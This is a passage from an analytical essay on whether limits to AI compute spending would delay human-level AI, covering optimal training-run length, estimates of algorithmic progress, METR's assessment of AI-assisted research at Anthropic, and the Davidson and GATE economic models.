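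Suppose the effective compute that a new run can perform per day grows at a continuous rate g, and the developer fixes its chips and methods on the day the run starts. For a run of L years that must end on a given date, the total effective compute is proportional to

L × e<sup>−gL</sup>

The first factor is the time spent training, and the second is the penalty for starting early. Starting a day earlier adds a fraction 1/L of a day's progress to the run and loses a fraction g. The total is greatest when the two are equal:

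L = 1 ÷ g

If effective compute grows by a factor f each year, then g = ln f. The faster the inputs improve, the shorter the best run. With the growth rates they had in 2022, Sevilla and colleagues calculated these limits:

| What improves while the developer waits | g | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
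| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

More recent growth rates shorten the limits. If developers' compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the combined inputs grow about 9.9-fold a year. The best length is then 1 ÷ ln 9.9 = 0.44 years, or about 5 months. If spending stops growing but hardware still improves 1.4-fold a year, the inputs grow 4.2-fold a year and the best length rises to about 8 months.

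Longer runs therefore make up for part of a slowdown, but the gain is small. Extending a run from 5 months to 8 gives the developer 60 percent more training time, but the run must start three months earlier, with hardware that is 8 percent less cost-effective and algorithms that are 25 percent less efficient. Effective compute rises by only about 10 percent, and the developer can't repeat the gain unless growth slows again.

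A developer whose runs had been too short would gain more. Switching from three-month runs to eight-month runs would give it 47 percent more effective compute, which is worth about three months of progress at the slower rate.

The calculation changes if developers can add new chips during a run, because they no longer have to wait for a larger budget. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026 and calculated a best run length of 10.2 months at the 2022 growth rates. At the newer rates, their formula gives 6.8 months while spending grows and about 8 months once spending stops growing, so the slowdown lengthens runs even less in this case.

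Epoch AI thinks developers can add chips in this way and leaves budgets out of its main estimate. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, it puts the limit on training time at 8.6 months. The training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once they reach the limit, training compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster, which is difficult because chips and power have long lead times.

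Developers don't seem to choose the length of their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examined 95 past runs, the longest of which took six months. On average, developers had used chips that were 2.5 years old, which gave them about half as much computation per dollar as the best available chips. New generations of chips appeared only every one to two years, so delaying a run by a few months would often have gained nothing. An Epoch AI researcher replied that developers mostly compare the improvement from further training with the attention and customers they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expected runs to last no more than about a year.

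While inputs grow 9.9-fold a year, a three-month training run gets 88 percent of the effective compute of the best possible run. Developers therefore lose little by finishing early, which helps explain why they can ignore the formula. When growth slows to 4.2-fold a year, a three-month run gets only 68 percent, so developers have a stronger reason to keep training.

The best length for a training run also depends on whether the developer owns its chips. The formula counts their full price against one run, although the developer can reuse them. A developer that rents pays only for the hours it uses, so it does better to wait and then train briefly on more chips, if it can find enough of them. A developer that owns its chips and can't afford newer ones benefits from waiting only if algorithms improve. If they improve 3-fold a year, its best run lasts 11 months, and its investors have to wait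 that much longer to learn whether the system was worth building.

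## Can better algorithms replace more compute?

In the earlier example, a developer with a $50 billion training system and a $100 billion spending ceiling was 25.3 years from human-level AI if algorithms did not improve, but only 5.9 years away if their efficiency tripled every year. If algorithms improve faster than that, the ceiling matters even less. Fast algorithmic progress is the strongest objection to the limited-room argument. But nearly all the evidence for it comes from years when compute was also growing fast, and some of the progress may depend on that growth.

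### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a newer model needs to match an older one. Suppose a 2023 model scores 70 percent on some test after 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training, and a 2025 model gets the same score after 10<sup>23</sup>. Algorithms would have become ten times as efficient in two years, improving by a factor of about 3.2 each year.

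Real pairs of models rarely match so neatly. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They took about the same compute to train, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI uses the relationship between scores and pretraining compute among other GPT models to estimate how much compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to reach the higher score. This gives a 2- to 5-fold improvement per year, which compounds to about 30- to 3,000-fold over five years, so even a well-documented pair leaves a lot of uncertainty.

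*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses many models at once. It estimates how much of the yearly gain in capability came from more compute and how much from better methods, and then expresses the gain from better methods as a saving in compute. In simplified form, the calculation is

yearly gain in efficiency = 10<sup>(points a year from better methods ÷ points from ten times the compute)</sup>

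Suppose better methods add 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Meta's Llama 2 family, ten times the compute added 19 points, so a year of better methods would be equivalent to using about 6 times the compute. In Llama 3.1, a similar increase in compute added only about 10 points, which would raise that figure to 32 times. When extra compute helps less, new algorithms appear more efficient, because the old methods would need more compute to match them. A high measured rate of algorithmic progress can therefore partly reflect smaller gains from scaling.

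### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in 2024 that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of capability had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which judges models by their benchmark scores, estimates a fall of about sixfold a year. An analysis of models released from 2023 to 2025 found a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year.

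The highest figures measure how quickly someone can match an existing model with less compute, which is easier than advancing the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. For example, DistilBERT, an early case of distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. A developer trying to close the capability gap has no human-level model to copy, so the catch-up rate is weak evidence of how long that will take.

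The catch-up figures are also fragile. Separate estimates for twelve levels of capability range from about 2 times a year to about 30,000 times. The median is 16, and an average weighted toward the better-supported levels is 57. Leaving out Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used compute inefficiently, lowers the weighted average to 44 but doesn't change the median.

Estimates for the frontier have problems too. Developers keep the training compute of most leading models secret. Many calculations assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is untrue. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. There is also too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. And if developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, progress on real work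 will be slower than progress on tests.

Epoch AI's best guess, after allowing for all this, is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The table applies each frontier estimate to the $50 billion system, with hardware still improving 1.4-fold a year:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years to human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 5.9 |
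| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Frontier models, judged by benchmarks | 6× | 4.0 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10× | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI's low end | All training | 2× | 8.3 |
| Epoch AI's high end | All training | 50× | 2.0 |

Even the lowest estimated rate of algorithmic progress would cut the wait to a third of the 25.3 years needed with hardware alone. The disagreement about rates therefore matters less than whether progress would continue at any of these rates if spending stopped.

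### Claude models trained on less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

The best evidence for the objection came in December 2026 from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. That total includes RL, according to a clarification that backslashN cites.

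GPT-4's pretraining took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a Claude model at this limit used only five times as much. If algorithms improved threefold a year between GPT-4's release and mid-2026, they became about 37 times as efficient. In that case, effective compute grew about 190-fold, and algorithms account for roughly 70 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If they improved sixfold a year, their share is nearly 80 percent.

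Kaplan expects this to continue. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run larger than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, as AI makes research more productive. His colleague Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), says progress could speed up even if training runs grow little. A 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run costs about $225 million, far below any plausible spending ceiling.

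This refutes only the version of the limited-room argument based on training runs. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026, more than forty times the price of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. The 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP figure may also exclude the compute used to train a larger teacher model. Better algorithms have let Anthropic keep its training runs small, but it has bought more and more compute to find them.

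### Better data and better algorithms

The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, since much of the progress comes from better data. Epoch AI points out that if algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. A gain that large is hard to believe given how similar the two models' designs are.

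Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of better data and better algorithms separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of training text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They trained models using old recipes on new text and new recipes on old text, with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

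That is slower than any of the frontier estimates in the table. One reason may be that Patel and Han used only public methods and text, whereas leading developers spend billions of dollars on their own data. Another may be that Patel and Han's models were tiny, trained with a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run, and some improvements work well only in large models.

Gains from data depend on compute differently from gains in design. Developers increasingly use models to filter or write training text, which takes chips, but they can reuse that text in every later model. A developer whose budget has stopped growing therefore keeps the benefit of the data it has, and could continue to improve it slowly.

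### Improvements that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms become more valuable as compute increases. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. With both designs unchanged, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP.

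Extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the improvements studied add up to an efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23 times a year. Most of it comes from the move to transformers and the better balance of model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022. Other innovations contributed little. On this account, developers made a few large discoveries and then got more out of them each year by using more compute.

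If that's right, the usual formula for effective compute, E = A × S × P, attributes to algorithms (A) some gains that come from spending (S). A would rise more slowly as soon as S stopped rising. A spending ceiling would therefore slow two terms in the formula instead of one, which would make the limited-room argument stronger than the measured rates suggest.

The evidence for this is thin at the scale that matters. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and no LSTM with more than 10<sup>17</sup>, so the figure for 10<sup>23</sup> is an extrapolation of at least five orders of magnitude. They also left out gains from better data and post-training. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before it wrote even though training compute grew little, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain but better data can.

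Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought accepts the logic but thinks the effect is small. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with made-up numbers. A company trains one model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the company measures a gain of 3.3 times. But suppose it used the 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the 2025 algorithms needed 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to match that one. The gain at constant compute is then 2.5 times.

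For the $50 billion system, progress at 2.5 times a year instead of 3.3 lengthens the wait from 5.5 years to 6.8. The correction is small because the company compares models only a year apart, and its compute doesn't grow much in that time. It would be far larger for studies like the one on transformers, which count many years of later scaling as part of an old discovery's benefit. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their algorithms every few months, and asks them to publish both kinds of measurement.

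### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work. Davidson's example is the mixture-of-experts design, a common form of sparse model. In his invented figures, it saves a tenth of the compute in a model trained with 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, but makes a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP four times as efficient. At the prices used earlier, a test costs about $225 at the smaller size and about $22 million at the larger. A researcher who can afford only small tests might well discard the idea.

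Researchers with good judgement can save some of this money by stopping hopeless experiments early and predicting more from small ones. More efficient algorithms also make it cheaper to train a test model of a given ability, but that helps little when researchers need to know how an idea behaves with ten times more compute than anyone has used.

To ask how far research labour can make up for missing compute, Davidson uses what economists call a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weight on the two inputs, it is

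Y = [½ × K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Y is the speed of research, K the compute available for it, and L the amount of research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. ρ describes how easily compute and labour can replace each other. When ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. When ρ is below 0, a fixed amount of compute limits the speed of research no matter how much labour there is.

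Take ρ = −0.4 and leave compute unchanged. Ten times as much labour gives

[½ + ½ × 10<sup>−0.4</sup>]<sup>−2.5</sup> = 2.4

times the research speed. A hundred times as much gives 3.9, and an unlimited amount gives 2<sup>2.5</sup> = 5.7. Other values of ρ lead to very different limits:

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as a limit) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
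| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, the rows still differ only slightly. They differ widely only when labour becomes far more plentiful than compute, and no developer has been in that situation. So we can't learn much about where the limit is, even from very good data from today's companies.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If that meant 8 times as much research labour, research would be 2.3 times as fast, according to the formula with ρ = −0.4. But code is a poor measure of research, because engineers may produce more code just because they have AI to write it, and good ideas may be scarcer than programs to test them.

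### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of how fast AI-assisted research now moves comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the results, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

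METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

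*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration within a year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

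These findings surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published its own estimate of at least 1.5 times.

### Reinforcement learning and research compute as alternative explanations

Anthropic's acceleration might also have come from RL, as nostalgebraist suggests. OpenAI's scores had already started rising faster with its first reasoning models, long before AI could do much of the research. On this view, Anthropic adopted this kind of training later and is now getting the same boost, which would not keep growing by itself.

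One of METR's results fits this explanation well. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times, as one would expect if other companies had already sped up during the earlier period and so raised the baseline. METR also suggests two other explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

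But RL can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's pretraining improved too. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. By November, an unreleased model had reached 0.225. Developers measure this loss before most RL begins, so RL could have lowered it only indirectly, for example by producing better training data.

Improvements in pretraining don't necessarily come from AI either. Anthropic, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, said the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". That is compatible with METR's 80 percent only if AI's contribution grew sharply between the work on Mythos Preview and the autumn. That could have happened, since Anthropic's researchers had Mythos to help them during that period.

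Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes an objection that matters more for the limited-room argument. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a simple model of research, originally Greenblatt's:

speed of progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

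If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 1.46, and doubling compute alone multiplies it by 1.37, so labour accounts for 55 percent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by that share attributes about 44 percent of the acceleration to AI labour, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half.

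Anthropic's accounts show that its spending on R&D compute in the first half of 2026 ran at 4.7 times the estimated rate for 2025, when it usually grows fourfold in a full year. Rising chip prices explain part of the increase, and the 2025 figure may be too low. Even so, the acceleration looks more like a company buying chips to make better use of its AI researchers than like algorithms replacing compute.

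### What the acceleration says about fixed compute

Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks METR's report makes an "intelligence explosion" somewhat more likely. He means a feedback loop in which AI improves algorithms, the better algorithms produce better AI researchers, and progress keeps accelerating even if compute doesn't grow. He considers what the report implies for each link in this loop.

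He has changed his view most on how much research labour each gain in capability provides. Two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced much more useful labour than he expected. He also thinks research effort may bring more progress than he had assumed, since some of the acceleration in late 2025 had causes other than AI.

He changes his mind only slightly about compute bottlenecks. Research at Anthropic sped up about twofold while training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without extra compute. But he thinks compute could plausibly cap research at several times today's pace, and a twofold speed-up is well below that limit. The speed-up also doesn't show what would happen if training runs stopped growing, because Anthropic's kept growing.

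Davidson wrote this ten days before Tadepalli's post. If much of the acceleration came from more research compute, the case against strong bottlenecks is even weaker, because Anthropic was adding both inputs at once.

### If compute stops growing while AI takes over research

Whether progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Davidson measures this with a ratio:

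r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency instead grows tenfold each year while inputs triple, r is about 2.1. Suppose AI does all the research, compute for experiments is never scarce, and doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1. Epoch AI describes published estimates of r as very uncertain, with values above and below 1.

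Scarce compute makes acceleration harder. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed chips multiplies research speed by only 2<sup>0.55</sup> = 1.46, so r has to be above 1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.8 for research to keep accelerating. If ρ is negative, research speed eventually reaches a limit, whatever the value of r. That limit might still be a long time off, and a limit of 32 times today's speed would allow an enormous amount of progress first.

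The $50 billion example shows what a lower limit would mean. The developer can double its spending once, after which hardware and algorithms have to supply a factor of 5,000. Suppose algorithms have been tripling in efficiency each year, and that efficiency rises with the total amount of research done so far, raised to the power r. From now on, research effort grows only as fast as hardware improves, by a factor of 1.4 a year. Automation may also give it a single boost of 5.7 times, the limit for ρ = −0.4. The waits for human-level AI are then:

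| Returns to research | No boost from automation | Research 5.7 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 10.9 years | 8.4 years |
| r = 2 | 7.5 years | 4.5 years |

The boost saves two and a half to three years here, which is a generous estimate because it assumes the whole boost arrives at once. Three of the four waits are longer than the 5.9 years that steady threefold progress would give, because algorithmic progress slows when growth in research inputs slows. All four are far shorter than 25.3 years. A spending ceiling therefore still delays human-level AI in this example, but by a few years rather than decades.

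That result depends on hardware continuing to improve. If the stock of compute stopped growing, research at 5.7 times today's speed would take about 22 years to supply the factor of 5,000 if r is 2, and about 800 years if r is 1. But if labour replaced compute as easily as Tadepalli's formula assumes, an r of 2 would be just enough for progress to accelerate even without more compute, and the ceiling might hardly matter.

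Nobody has observed a leading developer in either situation. Anthropic's algorithms improved quickly while its spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, and its rivals were expanding too. A developer could learn more by fixing one research team's compute for a year, giving the team as many AI researchers as it could use, and measuring how much the team slowed down.

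## Economic models that combine spending, hardware and algorithms

The calculations so far have mostly used fixed growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms. But the three affect one another, since useful AI attracts money, money pays for research, and AI does a growing part of that research. Economists and forecasters have built models that link these effects. Two of the most detailed are Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023) and *GATE* (2025), by a team at Epoch AI. Heavy early spending leaves less room to grow later in Davidson's framework, but it makes the next expansion cheaper in GATE.

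### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Davidson developed his framework at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. AI at the 20 percent mark could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

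Davidson uses the same formula for effective compute, E = A × S × P, but splits the spending, S, into two parts:

spending on the largest run = world spending on AI compute × share of it used for that run

The share of the world's chips used for a single training run can grow much faster than the total number of chips, but only until it reaches the largest share anyone is willing to devote to one run.

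Davidson's best guess is that the capability gap between the two kinds of AI is a factor of 10,000 in training compute, though he considers anything from about 10 to 100 million plausible. GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or a factor of about 100,000. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller estimate. A 10 percent larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as large might add 120. A model ten times as large needs perhaps 100 times the training compute, which would make the gap about 100. But this comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI may master some tasks long before others.

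The framework assumes that spending grows at roughly its past rate until AI could automate about 6 percent of tasks (3 percent in a footnote), when the world "wakes up" to AI's value. World spending on compute then doubles every three years, and research budgets grow faster. The largest run's share of the world's chips rises two- to threefold a year until it reaches a cap. Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky" because the framework doesn't represent anyone's reasons for investing.

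Real investors have not waited for this point to increase spending quickly. Davidson estimates that automating 1 percent of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to the world economy. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue understates what AI could do, but automating 6 percent of tasks still looks some way off. Yet the world's AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year, spending must have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Davidson assumed only 1.26-fold, even after wake-up.

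### How much room is left at wake-up

Davidson first estimates the crossing time without any help from AI. After wake-up, effective compute grows about fivefold a year while the share of chips is still rising, and about 2.5-fold a year once it has reached its cap. The more of that share developers have used up before wake-up, the sooner growth slows, as in the limited-room argument. These speeds give the following times to cross the gap:

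| Room left to raise the share | Gap of 100 | Gap of 10,000 | Gap of 10,000, with faster algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 years | 10.0 years | 5.5 years |
| Tenfold | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Hundredfold | 2.9 years | 5.7 years | 3.9 years |

The tenfold row matches Davidson's own answers of two to three years for a gap of 100 and about eight years for a gap of 10,000. With no room left, the larger gap takes two and a half years longer. Extra room eventually stops helping because the share can't rise fast enough to use it all.

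The last column assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and price-performance improves 1.4-fold. Davidson deliberately chose a much slower rate for algorithms, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years before wake-up. At the faster rate, having no room left causes a delay of 1.4 years instead of 2.5.

By this measure, developers still have a lot of room to scale up training runs. A $500 million training run takes under 0.2 percent of what the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could do in a year at 25 percent utilisation. In Davidson's projections the share reaches about 10 percent a few years after wake-up, so it could still rise more than fiftyfold. He expected the room for growth to shrink to a factor of between 10 and 100 by 2030, and it is already in that range. Using it would mean taking chips away from experiments and paying customers, which the simple calculation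 ignores.

### Feedback from automation

AI that can do part of the research speeds up the remaining progress toward human-level AI. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, so research goes at least twice as fast. With very large numbers of AI workers, it could go up to eight times as fast, a limit set by the tasks that only people can do.

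A simple calculation shows how much time this saves. Let x be the fraction of tasks that AI can't yet do, and suppose that x would fall at a steady speed of 1 without automation. The last 80 percent of tasks would then take 0.8 units of time. If automation raises the speed to 1/x, they take

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>0.8</sup> x dx = 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32

units, which is 2.5 times faster. Davidson's full simulations give almost the same factor.

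Going from 80 to 40 percent of tasks remaining takes three quarters of that shorter time, and automating the final 40 percent takes a quarter. Limited room to increase spending therefore causes the most delay soon after 20 percent of tasks are automated, when AI can do least to compensate. If automation shortens every wait 2.5-fold, the 10 years and 7.5 years in the table become 4 and 3, so having no room to increase spending adds about a year.

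The full model also includes delays and diminishing returns to research. With Davidson's best guesses, it gives 12 years without automation and 5 years with it. Across 10,000 simulations with different settings, the median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. These figures exclude simulations in which full automation doesn't arrive by 2100. The median is shorter than the best-guess result partly because Davidson rejected settings under which AI should already have automated more than it had, which lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

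In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives similar personal estimates, with a 50 percent chance that the crossing takes less than three years and a 20 percent chance that it takes more than ten.

The simulations also suggest that the crossing takes longer when developers have spent heavily before AI becomes useful. When Davidson lowered the median compute needed for human-level AI from 10<sup>36</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, measured with 2020 algorithms, the median crossing fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. One reason is that developers would then reach the 20 percent mark while using a small share of the world's chips, and could cross much of the gap just by using more of them. If even a modest system takes an enormous training run, developers will already be using many of those chips when the crossing begins, and will have much less room to add more.

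### How harder final tasks bring wake-up forward

If full automation takes 1,000 times as much compute as previously thought, but the compute needed for 20 percent automation is unchanged, the model oddly predicts that wake-up will come about two and a half years earlier, even though the easy tasks have not become any easier.

A critic traced this to the way the model's code spreads tasks by difficulty. It places every milestone using a single step length, the seventh root of the gap. Full automation is seven steps above the 20 percent mark, and 5 percent automation is two and a half steps below it. With a gap of 10<sup>4</sup>, each step is a factor of 3.7. With a gap of 10<sup>7</sup>, it is a factor of 10:

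| Tasks AI could automate | Compute needed, gap of 10<sup>4</sup> | Compute needed, gap of 10<sup>7</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>39</sup> FLOP |
| 50% | 10<sup>33.7</sup> | 10<sup>35</sup> |
| 20% | 10<sup>32</sup> | 10<sup>32</sup> |
| 10% | 10<sup>31.1</sup> | 10<sup>30.5</sup> |
| 5% | 10<sup>30.6</sup> | 10<sup>29.5</sup> |

The model stretches its compute requirements around a fixed point at 20 percent automation, so raising the requirement for full automation by a factor of 1,000 also lowers the requirement for 5 percent automation about twelvefold. Wake-up, the point when investment in AI starts to rise rapidly, happens at around 6 percent automation, so this investment comes sooner.

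This makes some sense, because tasks that vary widely in difficulty above the 20 percent mark may also vary widely below it. But the reason for thinking that hard tasks are harder often doesn't apply to easy ones. For example, hard tasks might need very large RL runs, while ordinary language models are enough for easy tasks. When the critic changed the code to keep the lower milestones in place, wake-up happened at the same time as before, and the crossing took 11 years instead of 8.6.

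This also weakens one of Davidson's more surprising conclusions. He argues that if we hold the difficulty of human-level AI fixed, a wider gap brings it sooner, because weaker AI starts attracting money and helping with research earlier. This conclusion holds in the model because spending there depends only on how many tasks AI could do. But real investors who learned that the remaining tasks were much harder than expected might well invest less, which could delay human-level AI.

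### How GATE represents training, running and investing

GATE simulates the world economy. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. This automation raises output, and some of the extra output funds more investment.

Training is a fixed cost in GATE, because a trained model can be copied for any number of uses. Running the model is a variable cost that rises with the amount of work it does. Compute used for training and compute used for running the model can partly replace each other. By default, a model trained with a tenth of the compute a task requires can still do the task if it uses 100 times as much compute while running. GATE allows up to 100,000 times as much, which makes up for a training run about 300 times too small. A modest system can therefore do many tasks it normally couldn't, but only where the result is worth the cost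 of the extra compute.

An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment, and the chips between training and running models. The planner tries to maximize the value of consumption over the whole future, counting later consumption for less. By default, the planner knows exactly how much compute each level of automation will take.

In GATE, larger models automate nothing new until they reach a certain amount of effective compute. An ordinary investor might give up after several generations of expensive models made no difference, but the planner keeps investing because it foresees the automation that comes later.

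GATE's planner can stop buying chips but can't turn them back into money, so its spending on them is sunk. Better algorithms make the chips it already owns more productive, while better hardware helps only new purchases. GATE assumes that chips wear out at 30 percent a year, which leaves 34 percent (0.7³) of a batch after three years. That rate is probably too high. Epoch AI took it from Titan, an old supercomputer whose original chips failed unusually often and whose replacement chips lasted much longer. The Delta research cluster replaced fewer than 1 percent of its chips a year. GATE already counts the better value of new chips separately, so its high rate of wear makes past spending look less useful than it is.

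GATE errs in the other direction on training. It adds each year's training compute to a single continuous run, so none is lost to failed models. While compute grows quickly, this has little effect, because the latest year makes up most of the total. But if a developer used the same amount of compute every year for five years, GATE would count this as a single run five times as large as any the developer had actually done.

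### The cost of expanding quickly

GATE has no fixed construction time. Instead, chips cost more the faster the planner adds them, as a stand-in for crowded factories and scarce equipment. Let u be the value of the chips bought in a year, at normal prices, divided by the value of the existing stock. With the default settings, the price rises by a factor of

[(1 + 2u)<sup>4</sup> − 1] ÷ 8u

Expanding the stock by a tenth in a year costs 1.3 times the normal price. Expanding it by half costs 3.75 times the normal price, and doubling it costs 10 times.

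The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, which would cost roughly $700 billion at Nesov's figure of $45,000 each. In GATE, buying the same amount again within a year would cost $7 trillion, or $2.6 trillion if the world already had twice as many chips. Heavy early spending makes the next purchase cheaper in GATE because a larger industry can fill an order of a given size more easily.

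This is partly right, since chipmakers do expand in response to orders, but the default costs look far too high. At the recent growth of 3.3-fold a year, the formula implies that chips should cost more than 50 times their normal price. In reality, price-performance kept improving, and AI spending in 2026 was nearly $1 trillion.

### Why GATE recommends investing $25 trillion at once

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the optimal investment in AI for 2025 in the GATE model was $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would produce at least that much value. If such AI is ten years away, bringing it forward by one year would be worth about $30 trillion today at a 5 percent discount rate.

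The planner has a reason to start immediately, even though AI will produce little at first, because spreading purchases over many years is much cheaper than catching up later. The high cost of expanding quickly also inflates the total, since under GATE's formula most of such a large sum spent on chips in one year would go towards overcoming shortages.

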